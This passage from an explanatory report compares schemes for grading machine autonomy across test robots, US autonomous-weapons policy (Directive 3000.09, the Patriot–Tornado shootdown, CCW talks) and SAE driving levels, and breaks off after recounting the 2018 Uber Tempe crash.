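Norris and Patterson warn that the full set of tests may be very expensive, and combining the two modes saves money because they can share a control station and a radio link. Combining them has no drawback if the robot can only work by tele-operation. For any other robot, the stakeholders should add a fourth column to the table and a test of the handover.

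Fixed automation has no column either. The NIST group discussed "scripted operation", in which a machine runs a preloaded sequence without adapting to changes, but did not count it as a mode. In the test plan, a robot that follows a preloaded list of map points runs in autonomous mode. Under the four-grade scheme, the same robot is only automated if it cannot adapt to what it meets on the way. Testing whether it avoids obstacles would show which grade it belongs in, if the stakeholders kept that requirement in their table.

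### ALFUS: measuring the task as well as the help

A control mode describes who drives the robot, but not how difficult the driving is. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents a framework that tries to measure both, developed through 17 workshops with government laboratories, developers and users. It gives the example of a washing machine, which, like the thermostat, needs no help while it runs but does not have a high level of autonomy. The ALFUS group eventually changed the name of its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

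The framework has three axes, each with its own measures:

- **Mission complexity** includes the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration with other machines, and how much the robot has to replan along the way.
- **Environmental complexity** includes obstacles, terrain, weather and radio interference.
- **Human independence** includes the share of the mission during which people intervene, the time they spend planning it, their workload, and how detailed their instructions are.

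One proposed measure of environmental complexity compares the moves available to a robot with the moves that would work:

environmental complexity = possible choices / correct choices

In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction works and the ratio is 1. If only one direction in eight works, the ratio is 8, and if none works it is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard a correct move is to carry out. Crossing a bridge may be a robot's only choice and a correct one, but a bridge barely wider than its wheels requires much more precise driving than a broad one. Huang and colleagues therefore add a separate difficulty rating based on how much clearance the robot has.

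The following example compares a mower on a fenced sports pitch with a robot that searches a collapsed building. All the figures are invented, and the scores run from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Mower | Search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mission | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Human intervention | 2 minutes, or 2% | 2 minutes, or 2% |
| Human planning | 3 minutes, or 3% | 3 minutes, or 3% |
| Subtasks | 3, such as following a line and turning | 12, such as mapping rooms and recognising survivors |
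| Directions that work at a typical point | 8 of 8, a ratio of 1 | 1 of 8, a ratio of 8 |
| Human independence score | 9 | 9 |
| Mission complexity score | 2 | 8 |
| Environmental complexity score | 1 | 9 |

If both robots need those two minutes of help, both are semi-autonomous under the four-grade scheme, and an employer could plan the same staffing for each. But the search robot does a much harder job in a much harder place, and the mower's record is no evidence that it could cope with rubble.

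The three scores can be averaged, but Huang and colleagues consider the result "probably an over-simplified index". With equal weights, the mower scores 4. A demolition machine that an operator steers throughout might score 1 for human independence, 6 for its mission and 5 for its environment, which also averages 4. A buyer who knew only that both machines were at "level 4" could not tell which one needed a full-time driver.

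Averages can also mislead within one axis. A robot may have excellent planning software but see too poorly to use it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the lower score may then be a better guide than the average.

ALFUS was far from finished in 2007. Several measures still had no scale, and the group could not always separate the mission from the environment. If a robot has to search a pile of rubble, the pile is part of both. The group also disagreed about whether human help makes a mission less complex. These problems make an exact score doubtful, but a buyer can still use the axes as a checklist. Huang and colleagues hypothesize, without data, that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the robot can do, on any of the three axes. This hypothesis explains why sending the mower into the collapsed building would be a mistake even though its independence score is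 high enough.

### Are levels useful?

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels, it concluded that they did not particularly help designers.

The Board's main objection was that autonomy levels draw attention to the computer, when the results depend on how well the computer and its operator work together. For example, a contractor that has to raise a robot from level 5 to level 6 may add a function but neglect the display that would let the operator understand what the robot is doing. The Board found that this approach produced brittle designs, which worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

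The Board also objected that a single level cannot describe a whole mission, because a system's functions can be at different levels at once and the division of work may change during the mission. It partly attributed the confusion to people who had turned Sheridan's descriptive levels into a series of development targets.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They would consider users at different ranks, from the person operating one vehicle to the mission commander. They would also follow how work is divided from the start of the mission to the end, and identify trade-offs, such as whether to optimise the system for expected conditions or make it better at handling surprises. This is useful for designers, but it doesn't give a buyer a way to reject a robot that falls short.

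The best reply to the Board is that buyers and regulators need some threshold. Huang and colleagues report that participants at the 2003 workshop said the government needed benchmarks to evaluate the autonomy that contractors proposed. The US Army needed defined levels to specify what it wanted from the robots in its Future Combat Systems programme. Some participants preferred named modes to numbers, while others replied that soldiers "relate to numbers better". Regulators have a similar problem. When Congress decided to fund only autonomous border towers, it had to define which towers qualified.

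This reply justifies a threshold for a particular task, but not a single number for a whole machine. A buyer could require a robot to cross 10 kilometres of gravel track in daylight and avoid every object taller than 30 centimetres, with no more than one intervention. That requirement is as easy to enforce as an autonomy level. It also avoids the Board's second objection, because it applies to one task in stated conditions. To meet the first objection, the buyer would have to add a test of the operator, such as how quickly they can take over when the robot signals for help.

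A commander who sends a robot out and reads its report afterwards does not intervene during operation. The Defense Science Board therefore went too far when it claimed that "there exist no fully autonomous systems" on the grounds that people supervise every system to some degree.

### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers more recent practical advice for people who test military systems. Weapons must also follow a separate policy, Directive 3000.09. The guidebook defines autonomy as "an agent or machine being delegated to perform a task" and being able to operate without external control. This is close to Newman's view that the user grants autonomy, but it adds that the machine must be capable of doing the task.

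The guidebook excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" and automation that assists with tasks in a human-operated system. It would exclude both a gate that opens whenever a vehicle approaches and cruise control in a truck with a driver. A robot with complex programmed rules is included even if it doesn't use machine learning. The guidebook therefore separates automation from autonomy, as the four-grade scheme does, but it doesn't specify how complex the rules must be, so a robot that follows a route and stops for obstacles could be included or excluded.

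A figure in the guidebook shows three levels of human interaction: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. So the Department of Defense has kept a set of levels, but it accepts one of the Defense Science Board's main points, that one system may use all three at different times.

One of the guidebook's examples is a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator guides it through the roadworks, and then it continues alone. Over the journey as a whole, the vehicle is semi-autonomous, although it may be autonomous for long stretches.

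Norris and Patterson's plan would test this vehicle in separate modes. The Department of Defense also wants testers to check the transitions between modes and what happens when the system relies on a person to intervene but nobody does. For this vehicle, a tester could leave the control room empty and see whether the vehicle stays safely at the roadside. This test would provide much of what is missing from the shared column.

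### Who is responsible for safety

The Department of Defense warns that when a machine acts without human control, much of the responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A human operator is an extra layer of protection, with years of training to recognise and avoid danger. Without an operator, the machine's makers have to anticipate those dangers and build in the right responses.

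In manual mode, the driver of a robot tractor is responsible for avoiding a pothole that could break an axle. In autonomous mode, avoiding it depends on the designer who specified how small a hole the tractor must detect, the developer who wrote the software, and the tester who chose the holes for the test course. If the tester used only one deep hole and the tractor then fails on a row of shallow ones, the person who pressed start could have done little to prevent the failure.

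The user keeps some responsibility. Somebody still decides whether to send the tractor down that track, and a semi-autonomous tractor still needs an operator to respond when it signals for help. The guidebook describes who must make a system safe, which is a separate question from who is legally liable after an accident. It acknowledges that accountability for the behaviour of autonomous military systems remains uncertain.

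Testers also face more danger because they may have to run a machine before anyone fully understands its risks. Norris and Patterson advise them to work in a remote place, keep someone ready at the kill switch, and change operators often so that nobody becomes tired or distracted. Even an autonomous robot therefore needs close human supervision during testing.

Careful testing takes time, which armed forces may not have. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that fielded autonomous technology had bypassed the formal test process because of the urgent demands of recent wars. Skipping tests is risky for any machine, but especially for an autonomous one, because there may be nobody in a position to notice a fault and stop the machine in time, as a driver might.

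## Weapons: who selects the target

Under *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the US armed forces separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones solely by who selects the target. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In *War on the Rocks*, a former Pentagon official whose office revised it describes the 2012 version as the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

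Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one that should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | The operator's position | Extra review by senior officials |
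|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | In the loop for selection | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | On the loop | Yes, unless it defends a base, vehicle or vessel against equipment such as incoming missiles |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it only uses something like jamming against equipment |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may do nothing except select the target. The weapon can search for potential targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. It could be almost fully automated in all of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions except decision, like the ship that proposes a turn and waits for the officer on watch to confirm it.

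The directive has no grade for automation, because it sorts weapons by what the person does, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A gun that follows one fixed rule, such as firing at any fast object heading for the ship, is autonomous under the directive but automated under the four-grade scheme. The directive excludes mines, which would otherwise count as autonomous because they explode without anyone choosing the victim. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed machines and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

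Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, told the Future of Life Institute that the definition was unclear because "select" might mean "detect". The 2023 text defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which rules out detection alone. But it also includes identifying "potential targets" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform itself. Software that labels a vehicle as an enemy tank has therefore identified a potential target, but it has selected the tank only if an attack follows without an operator's decision. To classify the weapon, an official has to check whether an operator makes that decision after the software labels the vehicle.

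### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use.

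The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or get more input from an operator. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, the officials also check that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

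The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or drones. Those that protect people must be for use against sudden or massed attacks. All of them may engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which presumably includes crewed aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual approvals for a military purchase. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

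According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, but many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it prohibits some. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also corrects this belief. According to the War on the Rocks article, advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there thought such weapons were forbidden.

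### A homing missile, a ship's gun and a weapon that searches

A homing missile is easy to classify if it locks on before launch, because the pilot picks one aircraft and the missile follows it. It is harder to classify if it starts looking for its target only near the end of its flight.

For example, a crew fires an anti-ship missile at a warship 60 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, the missile takes four minutes to arrive, and a warship moving at 15 metres per second can travel 3.6 kilometres in that time. The missile's seeker therefore has to search an area several kilometres across, and a ferry may have entered that area since the launch.

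The directive still classes this missile as semi-autonomous, provided that its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the target they selected. It does not set a minimum probability. A careful crew might achieve at best 99% in the open ocean and 60% in a busy strait, and the missile would be semi-autonomous in both places. The classification depends partly on how the crew use the missile, so an engineer could not determine it from the hardware alone.

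A ship's close-in gun is its last defence against incoming missiles. The gun's radar detects an approaching object, its computer works out whether the object threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. As an illustration, if the radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the gun has to start firing when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, an operator has 15 seconds to approve the target. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than four seconds for each. This lack of time is why the directive makes an exception for defence against sudden or massed attacks.

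The captain who switches the gun on has chosen a class of target, anything fast that is heading for the ship. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a "specific target group", so this doesn't count as selection and the gun is a supervised autonomous weapon. But a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group. If an officer designated one incoming raid and let the gun shoot at its aircraft in any order, the gun would be semi-autonomous, even though it would choose which to shoot at first.

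The supervisor's veto may also not prevent the first shot, because the definition requires only that the operator be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That can be enough with a gun, since an operator who sees it turn towards a friendly aircraft can cut the burst short, but a veto may come too late once a missile has left the launcher.

A weapon that flies to an area and searches it for a described type of target, such as a certain model of radar, is autonomous. An operator draws the area on a map and enters the description, but the directive states that a specific type of target is not a specific target group. The map and description are the weapon's operating limits.

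The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and attacks radars. Its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Israel has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) places it between categories because its users commonly program specific objectives before launch, but it can then loiter for up to two and a half hours. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a loitering weapon is not autonomous under the directive if it is only waiting for the right moment to hit a target a person has chosen.

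These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different missions. If analysts know that there is only one radar of a certain model in the area, an operator who enters that model has in effect selected an individual target. If a second such radar arrives an hour later, the weapon chooses between the two, although nobody has changed the weapon or its instructions. Whether the operator "selected" the target therefore depends on what the operator knew at launch and how long that information stayed true. Limiting the search to 20 minutes would do more to preserve the operator's choice than changing how the weapon is labelled.

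### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its crew has to order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the crew stops it. In the directive's terms, the semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous and the automatic mode is supervised autonomy.

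Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a US Navy aircraft whose pilot, Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the system misclassified White's aircraft and that he died "upon approval to fire".

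The other was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March with a pilot and a navigator. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army, and had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and witnesses from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), does not name the battery's mode, but it states that the battery's crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide, so people were in the loop.

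The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so could have destroyed the battery. The crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

The computer had identified the threat partly by its flight profile. The programmed criteria were very broad, because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

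The other clue was the lack of a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which military aircraft carry to answer coded radio queries automatically. The battery had sent its query in Mode 4, the encrypted form. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The navigator had checked the switches, and a ground check before the flight had found nothing wrong.

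All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The omission would have mattered if Mode 4 alone had failed, but not if the power failure had disabled the whole unit, as seems possible.

The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

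The summary calls this arrangement "autonomous" operation, but here the word means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, regardless of how much the machine did alone. As a result, the battery's crew had more decisions to make and less information to base them on.

Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that there was no single cause. The board also listed as contributory factors rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft, flight routes set without regard to where the batteries were, and misleading instructions for aircrew without working IFF. It made 12 recommendations. A senior commander added others, including an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

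The Register quoted a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The summary supports only the claim about reliance. It describes the crew as fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They had also obeyed their rules of engagement.

### Approval without control

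The crew had real authority, since the missile would not have launched if they had held fire. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. On this view, the crew's decision controlled the outcome, and they made the wrong one.

But the power to refuse only helps if the person can tell when to use it. The crew's main check on the computer was the IFF query, but the computer already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check only repeated evidence the computer had used. Headquarters could have provided independent evidence, but the battery lacked the equipment to receive it properly.

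Some invented figures show how little the symbol on the display could tell them. Suppose that 2,000 friendly flights pass a battery in a week, that one in 200 has an IFF fault nobody has noticed, and that one in ten of those descends in a way that fits the broad criteria. The result is one false alarm a week. If the enemy fires an anti-radiation missile once every ten weeks, and the computer always recognises it, the probability that an alarm is real is:

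0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

If the criteria were narrow enough that only one in 100 of the faulty flights fitted them, there would be 0.1 false alarms a week and the probability would rise to 50%. A crew that sees one alarm cannot work out this probability, because they would need to know how many friendly aircraft were flying, how often IFF fails and how often the enemy fires. The people who wrote the criteria were much better placed to find out.

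Waiting also seemed dangerous to the crew, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them within about a minute and nothing on the display distinguished one from a Tornado. Most people with the same training would probably have fired.

The approval was therefore nominal. In automatic mode, the battery would have launched on the same criteria, perhaps a little earlier. To exercise effective control, the crew would have needed evidence that the computer lacked, enough time to use it, and training that treated a refusal as a normal response. They had one minute, without that evidence or training.

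This conclusion applies to one launch and does not show that approval is useless in general. An accident inquiry has no reason to count the times a crew doubted an alarm and correctly held fire. Frick's report on the bank pilot has the same gap. To measure the value of approval, an air force would have to record the refusals too.

Almost everything the board blamed was settled before the symbol appeared: the criteria, the training, the missing codes and the flight routes. A grade that counts only human involvement during operation leaves out these factors. Friendly pilots would be safer near an automatic Patriot battery with good criteria and a full picture of the airspace than near a semi-automatic one with bad criteria and no link to headquarters, even though the semi-automatic battery has more human involvement.

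### For and against the directive

The best argument for the directive is that it draws its boundary at the most important decision, the selection of the target. Whoever selects the target determines who may die, whereas steering and timing affect how well the attack succeeds. The boundary also applies to any weapon, old or new, so no one has to settle whether its software counts as AI. The definition of an autonomous border tower, by contrast, begins with a list of technologies.

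The main objection concerns the directive's central requirement that both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person need only assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

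The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 white paper, reasonably arguing that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. If a rule gave a person 30 seconds to consider each target, that would be far too little time for a weapon that searches a town, but it would make a close-in gun useless.

However, the directive gives no criteria at all, which the need for flexibility does not explain. It could require each programme to state how long an operator will have, what evidence will reach the operator independently of the weapon, and how often operators correctly refuse bad targets in tests. The answers would differ between a gun and a loitering weapon, but reviewers could still reject poor answers. At present, operators must be trained in a weapon's limitations and have a display they can readily understand. These measures would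 have helped the Patriot crew but would not have given them evidence from a source other than the weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) also objects that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and calls for transparent reviews and few waivers. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, goes further and argues that the directive could help the development of these weapons instead of controlling it. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, partly supports this, since the experts it consulted found that the 2023 revision clarified the path to approval and added no major new limits. But a clear procedure can also stop a bad weapon, and the critics' case would be stronger if they could point to one that the review should have rejected, which secrecy makes difficult. Congress now requires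 an annual report on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and notice of any waiver, so at least some people outside the department should be able to judge those decisions.

A newer problem is that the target may be chosen outside the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

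Suppose software proposes 200 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer approves them for ordinary guided missiles. Every missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. But the officer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each decision, and perhaps no evidence except what the software supplies. An official who examined only the missiles would miss this and find nothing that needed senior review.

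### The rules in December 2026

CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new text, so the 2023 definitions may still be in force. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

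Congress may also intervene. The House Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate committee has approved a more detailed version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the new rules' passage through the full Congress uncertain.

The directive has no international equivalent, and governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. They discuss the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

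In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Support for using the resulting draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

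The experts remained divided on the human role. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the experts' March session wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The US directive requires judgment but not control. The Patriot crew exercised judgment, so a treaty that required "control" as well would improve on the directive only if it also specified what a person needs to have control.

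On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the parties agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Thoni expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation.

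*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

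Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, also presents it as a postponement. The parties did make some progress by moving from formulating elements to drafting an instrument and setting a period for that work. But they left open what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding. It may not cover the weapons in this section that are already in service, since talks under the convention have excluded existing systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

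Adopting the result as a binding protocol would again require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty outside the convention could avoid the veto, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including some that build the weapons.

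## Cars: who must take over when the system cannot cope

Carmakers and regulators usually describe a car's driving features with six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) defines in its standard J3016. The edition in force in late 2026 is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by a single decision, the selection of the target, but SAE divides driving into several jobs and classifies a feature by whether the person or the system does each one, including taking over when something goes wrong.

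### Four questions and six levels

SAE's definition of driving covers steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It leaves out decisions about where and when to travel. Four questions determine a feature's level:

- Who steers and controls the speed?
- Who watches the road and responds to what happens there?
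- Who is the fallback if the system fails or leaves its operating limits?
- Does the system have operating limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather?

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
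| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to respond to a request | Yes |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | No |

The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in the next street. SAE counts only features that drive for a sustained period. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver in charge, so a car with no other driving features is at Level 0.

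A lower-level feature can work in more places than a higher-level one. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz planned to give some Californian drivers early access in December 2026 to a driver-assistance system that covers a journey from point to point. Driver assistance is at most Level 2, so these drivers have to supervise the whole journey. By contrast, one of SAE's examples of a Level 3 feature works only in dense motorway traffic, where its user can stop watching the road until the traffic clears.

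### Supervising or standing by

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and a lorry has broken down in its lane. At Level 2, the software may well brake for the lorry, but the driver has to watch the road in case it doesn't. At Level 3, the software has to deal with the lorry or request that the person take over, and the person does not have to watch the road until that request comes.

SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request to take over. The person then drives manually or brings the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. At 60 mph, the car covers about 130 metres in five seconds. In that time, the person has to put down a phone, look up, work out what is wrong and take the wheel. If nobody responds, another mechanism may stop the car in its lane.

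Level 2 and Level 3 cars both steer and brake by themselves, so a driver could easily confuse them. They differ in what the designer expects of the person. SAE assigns these roles according to the system's design, not the person's conduct, so someone who neglects the road at Level 1 or 2 is still the driver, and watching a film in a Level 2 car does not make it a Level 3 car. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but a car's level doesn't show whether anyone is performing them.

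Level 2 depends on people watching for failures that seldom happen, which they do badly. Level 3 removes that task but depends on the software recognising early enough that it cannot cope. Robots that request help have the same weakness.

### When the system is its own fallback

At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Passengers in a driverless taxi therefore don't need to be able to drive. If the taxi develops a serious fault, it might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for assistance.

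Some Level 3 systems can also pull over, for example where the shoulder is clear. They remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so every time it is needed. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists clearer wording on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 among the main changes in the current edition.

SAE allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the car's current path, which could be the middle lane of a busy road. The car may not be in a safe place, and the passengers may still need somebody to move it.

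Level 5 removes the operating limits. The system must be able to drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a typical human driver reasonably could. It may still refuse to drive on a flooded road that would also stop a person. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, describes Level 5 as still very hard to achieve.

### Why the industry avoids "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous"

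SAE discourages the word "autonomous", partly because of its older meaning of self-governance. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives another reason, that even a highly independent car depends on communication and cooperation with others. SAE has nevertheless used the word in the title of its magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, which in 2022 quoted an engineer as saying that the term had been inappropriate since the first edition of J3016.

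The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, points out that "semi-autonomous" could describe a car with adaptive cruise control or one that drives itself in certain circumstances. The term therefore does not distinguish Level 2 from Level 3. In robotics, the dispute over "semi-autonomous" is mainly about when a person takes over, but a car buyer who misunderstands the term might stop watching the road.

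The levels fit the four grades only roughly. Level 1 is closest to automation, Level 3 to semi-autonomy, and Levels 4 and 5 to autonomy. The fit fails in several places:

- **Level 2** does more than follow fixed steps, because it adapts to bends and traffic, but it never works unsupervised. "Semi-autonomous" is the nearest grade, which puts it together with Level 3.
- **Level 0** can include automation, such as emergency braking, and SAE has no level for integration.
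- **Level 4** can apply to a small part of a journey. A car that parks itself after its owner has driven to the shops is autonomous for parking, but the trip as a whole is semi-autonomous.

SAE's most useful addition is to specify who must take over when the system cannot cope. Counting interventions alone would give a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car the same score on a day when neither needed help, even though only the Level 3 car needed someone ready to take over.

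### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

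The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
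| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her, so a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. With only one position, it could not calculate which way she was moving, so it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed she would stay in her lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

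Uber could have foreseen a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people doing this and had been trained for it.

### Braking that waited for the operator

Uber had also restricted emergency braking to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software withheld braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator.

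After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows how this worked against the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, and she was some 22 metres away. The distance needed to stop is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

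19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The car could not stop in time without exceeding Uber's braking limit, so the software did not brake hard. The car hit her at 39 mph. Harder braking would have reduced that speed, even if it had not prevented the crash.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off because both systems used radar on the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic, but a track test by Thatcham Research also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

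### The operator and the company

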